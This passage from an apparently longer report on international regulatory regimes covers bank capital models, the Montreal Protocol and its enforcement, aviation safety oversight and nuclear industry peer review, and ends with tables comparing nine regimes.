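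Both accounts can be true, but evidence from Germany suggests that incentives mattered as well as knowledge. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared loans under banks' own models with loans under standard risk weights. Default rates on the modelled loans were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models had predicted. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, so their loan officers seem to have recognised risks that the estimates sent to the regulator left out.

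Regulators could also have got a useful warning without relying on what the banks knew. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Haldane and Vasileios Madouros looked at about 100 large banks and found that simple leverage in 2006 was a better predictor of which ones would fail than the risk-weighted ratios were. A supervisor can calculate leverage from a published balance sheet. A leverage limit would work less well as the only rule, because banks would then have a reason to fill their balance sheets with the riskiest assets.

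The EU still lets banks use models for many loans and relies on the floor to limit the damage. The American proposal would end the use of models for credit risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). American supervisors would no longer have to judge thousands of estimates that the banks understand better than they do. But banks would again have a reason to look for the riskiest loan in each category.

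## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits the production and trade of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its members report their own figures, as banks do under the Basel accords, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. Every UN member state has joined. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small staff in Nairobi, reports that members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

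### A treaty before the proof

The ozone layer, 15 to 30 km above the ground, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids because these gases don't burn, poison anyone or react with much. But this stability also lets them drift upwards intact until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

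Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. When talks on a treaty began, they proposed that every country do the same. The European Community had capped its capacity to make CFCs at a level above what its factories were producing, and it proposed a similar cap for everyone. Neither proposal would have cost its sponsors much. The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 commits its members to research and sharing information but sets no limits on CFCs.

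Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Halley station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third in recent Octobers. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some researchers blamed chlorine, others solar activity or a change in the winds, and the diplomats negotiating the Protocol agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty in Montreal. That month, American research aircraft were flying into the hole from Chile. The mission's scientists found the most chlorine monoxide (ClO, the product of the first step) where there was the least ozone, and announced this two weeks after the signing.

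The first limits were weak. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. For halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, they accepted only a freeze. By a rough calculation, releases of CFC-12, the most common CFC, had to fall by nearly 80 percent, far more than the required half, just to stop the amount in the air from growing. The air held about 9 million tonnes of it, and about 1 percent, or 90,000 tonnes, broke down each year, while the world released more than 400,000 tonnes a year.

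### Factories, ports and money

The treaty doesn't tell governments which uses of CFCs to end. It limits how much each country produces and how much it consumes, by a simple definition:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Officials could track CFCs by counting tonnes at ports and at the few dozen factories that made them, rather than inspecting the hundreds of millions of refrigerators that contained them. Each government could then choose the cheapest cuts, for example by banning CFCs in spray cans while still allowing them in asthma inhalers. Countries can also trade off one chemical against another in the same group. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. CFC-113, which electronics companies used to clean circuit boards, has a weight of 0.8, so a country that gave up 100 tonnes of it could keep 80 more tonnes of CFC-11.

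From 1990, members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Non-members that proved they were keeping the limits were exempt from these restrictions. Article 4 of the protocol, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, defines a non-member separately for each chemical. A country that had ratified the 1987 treaty but not the amendment covering carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, counted as a non-member for trade in that chemical. Countries therefore also faced pressure to ratify later amendments.

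This ban imposes the exclusion cost in the earlier tipping example, and that cost grew as more countries joined. The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. South Korea, which exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, because most governments don't recognise it as a state, but it kept to the limits anyway to protect its exports. Members have rarely had to apply the ban, which suggests that the threat worked, though many countries would have joined without it.

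China and India had large home markets and less to fear from a trade ban. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits, as long as they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled CFCs per person a year. China and India had about 2 billion people between them in 1990, so this allowance would have let them use 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world had used in 1986. Neither country signed in 1987, and both wanted to know who would pay for the substitutes.

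In London in June 1990, the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, a side payment from industrial countries that covers only the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory must change its compressors to use a new gas, the fund pays for the conversion but not for a bigger factory. Seven industrial and seven developing countries run the fund, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

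### How a half cut became a phase-out

Members can change the treaty in two ways. An amendment adds new chemicals and binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every member about six months after official notice, without another vote in any parliament. The adjustment agreed in London to end CFC production took effect in March 1991, while the London amendment that added more chemicals took effect only in August 1992.

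| Meeting | CFC limit in industrial countries | CFC limit in developing countries | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | The same, ten years later | Five CFCs, three halons |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 2010 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 | HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs), methyl bromide |

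The limits allowed small exceptions for essential uses. In 2007 the members used another adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs by about ten years. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN's environment programme when the Protocol was signed, later called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express.

An adjustment needs only a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. But governments have always preferred consensus. When two countries competed for a committee seat in July 2026, the Ozone Secretariat warned that a vote would be the first in the treaty's history. The rule may still matter, because a country that blocks agreement on tighter limits knows the others could outvote it.

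Expert panels supply the evidence for these decisions. The treaty requires a review at least every four years, and separate panels cover the science, the effects on people and nature, and the technology and its costs. NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, helps to run the science panel, whose timetable for 2026 includes two sets of drafts, outside review and a week-long meeting in Geneva to agree on the summary.

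The technology panel includes engineers from companies that use the chemicals. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the panel did much to speed up the phase-out, because engineers who shared solutions showed governments how fast they could go. The companies had reasons not to exaggerate the difficulty in the way that banks understated their risks. A company that declared a problem impossible could lose business to a competitor that solved it, and it needed a substitute before supplies ran out.

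### Russia misses the deadline

A government that expects to break the limits can report itself to the Implementation Committee, which has ten members, two from each region of the world. Other countries in the treaty or the secretariat can also report it. The committee asks for an explanation, agrees on a plan with dates and recommends help. The meeting of all treaty members can then issue a caution or, as a last resort, suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member.

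Russia was the hardest case. As an industrial country, it had to stop making CFCs by January 1996, but in May 1995 it told the other members that it and several neighbours would miss the deadline. Its economy had shrunk by more than a third since the end of the Soviet Union, and its factories could not pay for the change. It could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, which serves only developing countries. Meanwhile, smugglers were selling Russian CFCs in Europe and the United States.

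That December the protocol's members supported aid for Russia, provided it supplied data and a detailed plan. They also restricted its CFC exports to other former Soviet republics. Russia objected, but the decision stood. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that works with the World Bank, then paid for conversions at Russian companies. In 1998 a group of governments promised about $19 million more to close the factories that made the chemicals. The last factory stopped production in December 2000, almost five years late.

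Russia failed to comply because it lacked the means, the kind of lapse Chayes and Chayes expect, and aid did get the factories closed. But the aid was conditional. David Victor, in *The Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1998), stresses that the Global Environment Facility released money only as Russia's progress satisfied the committee. The export restriction was also, in effect, a penalty. The committee remains active, and in November 2025 the members adopted nine decisions it had proposed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

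### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. All countries had to stop producing the gas by 2010, and reported production fell to almost nothing. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks it, so emissions should have fallen year by year rather than stopping at once.

Scientists can estimate emissions of CFC-11 without knowing where they come from. If 100,000 tonnes of the gas break down in a year but the amount in the air falls by only 40,000 tonnes, someone must have released the other 60,000. The estimate is easier than for most gases because CFC-11 has no natural sources, though changes in the winds can distort it for a year or two.

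In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported the discrepancy in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, using air samples from NOAA's worldwide network. Emissions were about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, then rose to about 67,000. The gas was more plentiful in the northern hemisphere than expected, and samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain a rise that started so suddenly.

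That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, questioned Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which lie downwind of China, and weather records to work out where the air had come from. Eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from the rest of China well enough to show where the remainder came from.

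Chinese officials said they had found only small amounts of illegal production, but they increased inspections and closed some workshops. Global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, and those from eastern China returned to about their earlier level, although nobody had imposed a penalty. Publicity and the prospect of further measurements probably helped, but the Chinese government also had its own reasons to enforce its laws.

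Like satellites in nuclear arms control, the air samples provided evidence without anyone entering the country. They also contradicted official figures that the treaty gave the secretariat no power to inspect. But they detected the problem about five years after it began and could not identify a factory. Campaigners found the foam makers by talking to them. Measurement also requires stations in the right places, and the network still has large gaps. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members could not agree on arrangements for new stations at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda.

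A similar gap between reported and measured emissions remains for HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. HFC-23 warms the climate nearly 15,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Reported emissions dropped after 2014, but air measurements showed no such fall. The American environmental group NRDC estimates that the gap peaked in 2019 at 15,000 tonnes, equivalent to 222 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions began to fall after scientists publicised the gap in 2020. In Kigali, members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

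### The ozone layer in December 2026

CFCs last for decades, so the ozone layer heals slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stay in place. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which co-sponsors the assessments, repeats these dates in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The scientists have finished a summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025) notes that the preliminary findings they presented to the protocol's members showed chlorine and bromine from the controlled chemicals still declining.

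This year's ozone hole was nevertheless the seventh largest in 48 years of records. It reached about 27 million square kilometres on 18 September, after unusually strong polar winds had kept the Antarctic air cold and isolated. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in three decades, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that this year's hole would have been roughly 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

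The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, such as plastics, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that both assumptions were wrong. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which reports their figures, this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes. If that continues, it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The treaty's members discussed the exemption in November 2025 but did not agree on what to do.

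Judging how much the treaty achieved means guessing what would have happened without it. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3 percent a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, since the United States and others had begun to cut CFCs on their own and would surely have done more as ozone disappeared. But even with much slower growth, production would have added to a stock of CFCs in the atmosphere that was already too large.

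### Kigali and the climate

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, don't harm ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The science panel told members that the HFCs released in 2024 will warm the climate more than all the ozone-depleting chemicals released that year. In October 2016 the members agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which uses the Protocol's existing methods to cut HFCs. Industrial countries began cutting their use in 2019 and must cut it by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80 percent, while India, the Gulf states and a few others have until 2047 to cut it by 85 percent. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

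By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Those that had not include Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. They lose little by waiting, because the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment starts only in 2033.

Money is a more immediate problem. The treaty's technology panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica reports. In Kigali, the members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new and the rest is unspent money from earlier years. The budget for 2024–2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the new sum adequate. The large unspent balance suggests that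 projects have been moving more slowly than planned, so the shortfall may do little damage at first. But the total is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, and developing countries accepted the HFC limits expecting help to meet them.

### Was it an easy case?

Sceptics say the Protocol succeeded because the problem was easy. A few companies made CFCs, the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone, and DuPont, the largest producer, hoped to sell the substitutes.

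In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein cites official estimates from the time that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would gain about $1.4 trillion even if it alone cut its CFCs. These figures depend on forecasts far into the future, but a tenth of that $1.4 trillion would still be more than six times the cost. The United States therefore did not face a prisoners' dilemma, because it stood to gain from cutting its CFCs whatever other countries did.

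DuPont's role is less clear. It made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It could expect to charge more for substitutes, which fewer competitors knew how to make. But it had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In March 1988, six months after the signing in Montreal, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The company did not promise to end production until later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. Its resistance to further cuts makes it unlikely that DuPont had planned the ban for its own profit.

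The claim that substitutes were available is true of some uses but not others.

| Use | What existed in 1987 | What replaced CFCs or halons |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Propane, butane and pumps, all cheap and on sale | The same |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a, known to chemists but not in commercial production | HFC-134a, from factories that opened from 1990 |
| Cleaning electronics | No generally accepted substitute | Water, other solvents, or methods that needed no cleaning |
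| Fire extinguishers | No single substitute for halons | Other gases, sprinklers and recycled halons |

Spray cans used roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs, so industrial countries that had not already banned CFCs in sprays could make the first 20 percent cut by switching to alternatives already on sale. They could not have ended all CFC use with those alternatives. Chemical companies had little reason to build factories for HFC-134a, a substitute that cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced, until they knew governments would restrict CFCs. The treaty gave them that certainty, and the new substitutes then made it easier for governments to agree on a phase-out.

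James Murdoch and Todd Sandler give the sceptics some support in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). They studied 61 countries and concluded that the CFC cuts up to 1989 looked much like what governments would have made voluntarily, which makes the original treaty fairly shallow by the measure of Downs and colleagues. But Murdoch and Sandler's data stop before the phase-out, the Multilateral Fund and most of the trade ban. China and India had much less reason than the United States to act alone, and they agreed to give up CFCs only after other countries had offered to help pay.

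## Safety in civil aviation and nuclear power plants

A plane crash or reactor accident does most of its physical damage in one place, whereas CFCs from any factory harm the whole ozone layer. But an accident can hurt every operator in the industry. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, and by May 2012 Japan had stopped all of its own. Airlines are less exposed to one another's mistakes, because most passengers keep flying after a crash, but they depend on foreign controllers, airports and aircraft makers. Operators therefore want their peers to be careful, but they are still tempted to save on their own repairs and training, since accidents are so rare that a careless operator may go decades without one.

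### Standards and the right to refuse them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 members, grew out of the Chicago Convention of 1944. The convention has 19 technical annexes, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. ICAO's council of 36 governments adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object.

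A government that can't or won't follow a standard has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ, which is called filing a difference. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the standards as "presumptively binding", so a government that files nothing has in effect promised to comply. The right to opt out makes strict standards easier to adopt. But many governments don't report their differences, so the lack of a filing is only weak evidence that a government complies.

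Members must recognise one another's pilot and aircraft certificates, but only if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. A country that falls short can therefore lose access to foreign airports.

ICAO began compulsory audits of national regulators in 1999. It publishes the scores but cannot ground airlines. Its inspectors ask at least 851 questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI*. Costa Rica's score fell from 89.7 percent in 2017 to 61.9 percent in 2025. The world average was 69 percent, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Regulators did worst at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and inspecting airlines.

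### Enforcement at the destination

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The FAA then began to check whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency judges the country's regulator rather than individual airlines. Category 1 means that the regulator meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means that it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add routes, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights as their own.

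This can be unfair to a careful airline. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) points out that when the FAA downgraded Malaysia in 2019, Malaysia Airlines had passed the airline industry's own safety audit. But a downgrade gives airlines a reason to press their government to hire inspectors.

In India, an ICAO audit led to American pressure. ICAO's auditors raised two serious concerns about the Indian regulator in December 2012. India resolved them by August 2013, but the FAA sent its own team the next month and downgraded the country in January 2014, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). The main problem was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, and India regained Category 1 in April 2015. The FAA audited India again in November 2026 and will take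 months to announce the result. Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* reports that the Indian regulator carried out two rounds of airline inspections before the visit and planned a third. Some of this was probably last-minute preparation for the audit.

Mexico was in the FAA's Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. In its latest assessment, the FAA reviewed 339 items and found 21 problems, according to La Crónica de Hoy's *México mantiene la Categoría 1 en seguridad aérea* (2026). Mexico keeps its Category 1 rating for now, and the FAA is due to return this month and announce a new result in February.

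European governments at first banned unsafe airlines one country at a time. In 2005, an airline banned by some of them landed at the nearest airports across the border and bused its passengers the rest of the way, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). Airlines from the countries that had imposed the ban also suffered retaliation. After a series of fatal crashes that year, the EU agreed on a common list of banned airlines, which made bans harder to evade and made it harder to retaliate against individual countries.

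The EU's list now bans 154 airlines. Of these, 126 come from 16 countries whose regulators the European Commission considers inadequate (KT Press, *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies*, 2026). Another 22 are Russian, and the EU banned the remaining six individually (The Brussels Times, *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*, 2026). The European Commission (2022) insisted that the Russian bans were not sanctions; the airlines were flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates. In June 2026 the EU removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines after 20 years on the list. A country whose airlines do little business in Europe can tolerate a ban for a long time.

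Sarmidi and colleagues compared passenger numbers in six countries that the FAA had downgraded with those in twelve other countries, and estimated that a downgrade reduced passenger traffic by 22.7 percent. The estimate is very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about 42 percent to a rise of 3 percent. They also cite a 2015 study of the Philippines, which found that the FAA downgrade had little effect but the EU ban reduced tourism considerably. Neither study measured accidents, so they don't show whether flying became safer.

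### Investigation without blame

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hillside near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

Two years later, NASA started a confidential reporting system for the FAA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. ICAO's Annex 13 reflects the same thinking, since it has investigators look for causes to prevent future accidents, without assigning blame. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered and where its operator is based can take part. Investigators should publish a final report within a year if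 possible.

Accident investigation reports are often late, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has complained that the delays hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Prosecutors can also bring charges regardless of Annex 13, which may make pilots less willing to talk.

ICAO and IATA (2026) both publish accident figures, but they count different flights and define accidents differently.

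| | ICAO, 2024 | ICAO, 2025 | IATA, 2024 | IATA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 | 244 | 394 |

Fatal accidents fell by more than half in 2025 by ICAO's count but rose by IATA's. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that a single Air India crash, at Ahmedabad in June, killed 260 people, about two-thirds of the deaths ICAO counted that year. Fatal accidents are so rare that one year's figures are almost no help in judging whether the rules are working.

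Flying has become much safer over the long term. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines and instruments that warn of high ground account for much of the improvement, so the figures don't show how much the international regime contributed. The risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than thirty times that in the safest, although all of them have the same standards on paper.

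### Hostages of each other

A warning also failed to reach the people who needed it before the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did little harm, and nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island about it.

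American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' fear that one more bad accident at any plant would ruin them all.

Suppose that each of 50 companies has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an accident that would cost every company $2 billion in lost business and new rules. Each company would lose an average of $100 million a year, but only $2 million of that would come from accidents at its own plants. Even a careful company could reduce the other $98 million only by influencing its peers.

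INPO's teams include experienced staff from other companies. They spend about two weeks at a plant, watch people work and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the grades within the industry but keeps them from the public so that staff will speak frankly. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's grade by name, and none of them wanted to be at the bottom.

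Financial incentives reinforced the embarrassment. The companies jointly own an insurer that uses INPO's grades in setting premiums. If an accident at any U.S. plant costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law requires all reactor owners to share the rest of the cost, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric for years over its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were at fault, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the NRC, because executives know that the government can shut a plant if they ignore their peers.

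Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably helped, though the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both organizations missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure.

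### Peer review across borders

The Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union in April 1986 also followed a missed warning. Tests at a similar reactor in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers knew this, but the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. In May 1989, power companies from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modeled on INPO.

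Almost every nuclear power plant operator belongs to WANO, which sends teams from its members to review one another's plants, but WANO has less backing than INPO. Its members answer to dozens of different governments, and no single regulator has the power to close any plant WANO criticises, wherever it is. Its reports are confidential, and reviews were originally voluntary.

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, governments promised to give their regulators enough staff and money and to keep them separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years each government reports on its plants, and the others send written questions and discuss the answers in Vienna. The convention provides for no penalties and no inspections like those the IAEA carries out under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

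Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). But Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2000 an engineer told the ministry that TEPCO had hidden cracks in its reactors, and officials passed his name to the company. IAEA reviewers who came by invitation in 2007 judged the regulator independent in practice and merely suggested that Japanese law make this clearer.

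TEPCO originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. TEPCO told the regulator about the calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of about that height flooded the plant and cut off power to the cooling systems. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulators had come to serve the companies they were supposed to control. Foreign reviewers could have asked harder questions, but they had no authority to order TEPCO to build a sea wall, and neither did anyone else outside Japan.

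Afterwards, WANO's members agreed to have every plant reviewed every four years, and Japan created a separate regulator. Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require governments to bring older plants closer to modern standards. The United States and Russia opposed this, and in 2015 the convention's members instead adopted a declaration that is not legally binding.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

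Aviation's most serious recent failure began with the FAA, the agency that rates other regulators. Boeing had added software to its 737 MAX that could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots' manual didn't mention the software. The FAA had handed much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had not properly understood the software. Other countries relied largely on the American certificate, as they usually do, because repeating the whole assessment would take years.

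A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU a day later, and the FAA the day after that. European regulators ran their own tests before they let it fly again.

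Accepting another country's certificate saves a great deal of work, but it can spread one regulator's mistake to every country that does so. The FAA had used a rating to warn India, but foreign governments had no such rating with which to warn the FAA. Foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, but only after a second crash.

### When an industry can police itself

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked under unusual conditions. It had a few dozen members, which could see how the others were performing and would all suffer if one had an accident. A regulator could also close their plants. The members sold electricity mostly in separate regions, so they lost little competitive advantage by sharing their methods.

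The American chemical industry started a similar programme, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow a code of practice, but at first they faced no outside checks and no real penalty for ignoring it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and probably more slowly. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their image. The study measured emissions, not accidents, but a firm that could ignore the code on emissions could also ignore it on accident prevention.

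After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. It warned that oil companies would be more reluctant than nuclear operators to share knowledge because they compete on technology, and that the institute would need a stronger government regulator behind it. The commission also wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, but the industry set up its new safety centre within that lobby in 2011.

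## What the regimes have in common and where they differ

The seven cases contain nine regimes, because chemical and biological weapons have a treaty each, and aviation and nuclear power have separate bodies.

| Regime | Type of danger | What it controls | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian arms treaties | Rivalry between two states | Missiles, bombers, deployed warheads | Each side, with satellites and inspectors | Each side, by responding in kind |
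| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Weakest link: a state that wants to be the exception | Nuclear material | IAEA | Security Council, but often the United States alone |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The same | Toxic chemicals and the plants that make them | OPCW | Members, by suspending rights; Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same | Germs and toxins with no peaceful purpose | Nobody | Security Council, in theory |
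| FATF | Weakest link: lax or poor states | Checks on customers and payments | Officials from other countries | Banks that avoid listed countries |
| Basel accords | Free-riding | Bank capital | National supervisors | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol | Free-riding | Production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals | Governments, which report their own figures, and scientists, who sample the air | Other members, through trade |
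| Civil aviation | Partly a need for common rules, partly neglect | Airlines and their regulators | ICAO, the FAA and the EU | The FAA and the EU, by restricting flights |
| Nuclear power safety | Neglect that hurts the whole industry | How companies run their plants | Teams from other companies | National regulators, if they choose |

The regimes also differ in what a state loses by staying out, what it gains by joining, and how members change the rules.

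| Regime | Exclusion cost | Side payments | How rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian arms treaties | Only the rival's response | American help with dismantling weapons after 1991 | New agreement |
| NPT | Loss of nuclear trade, risk of sanctions | Civilian nuclear technology | Amendment, so far never used |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Small loss of trade | Help with peaceful chemistry | Short procedure for the chemical lists |
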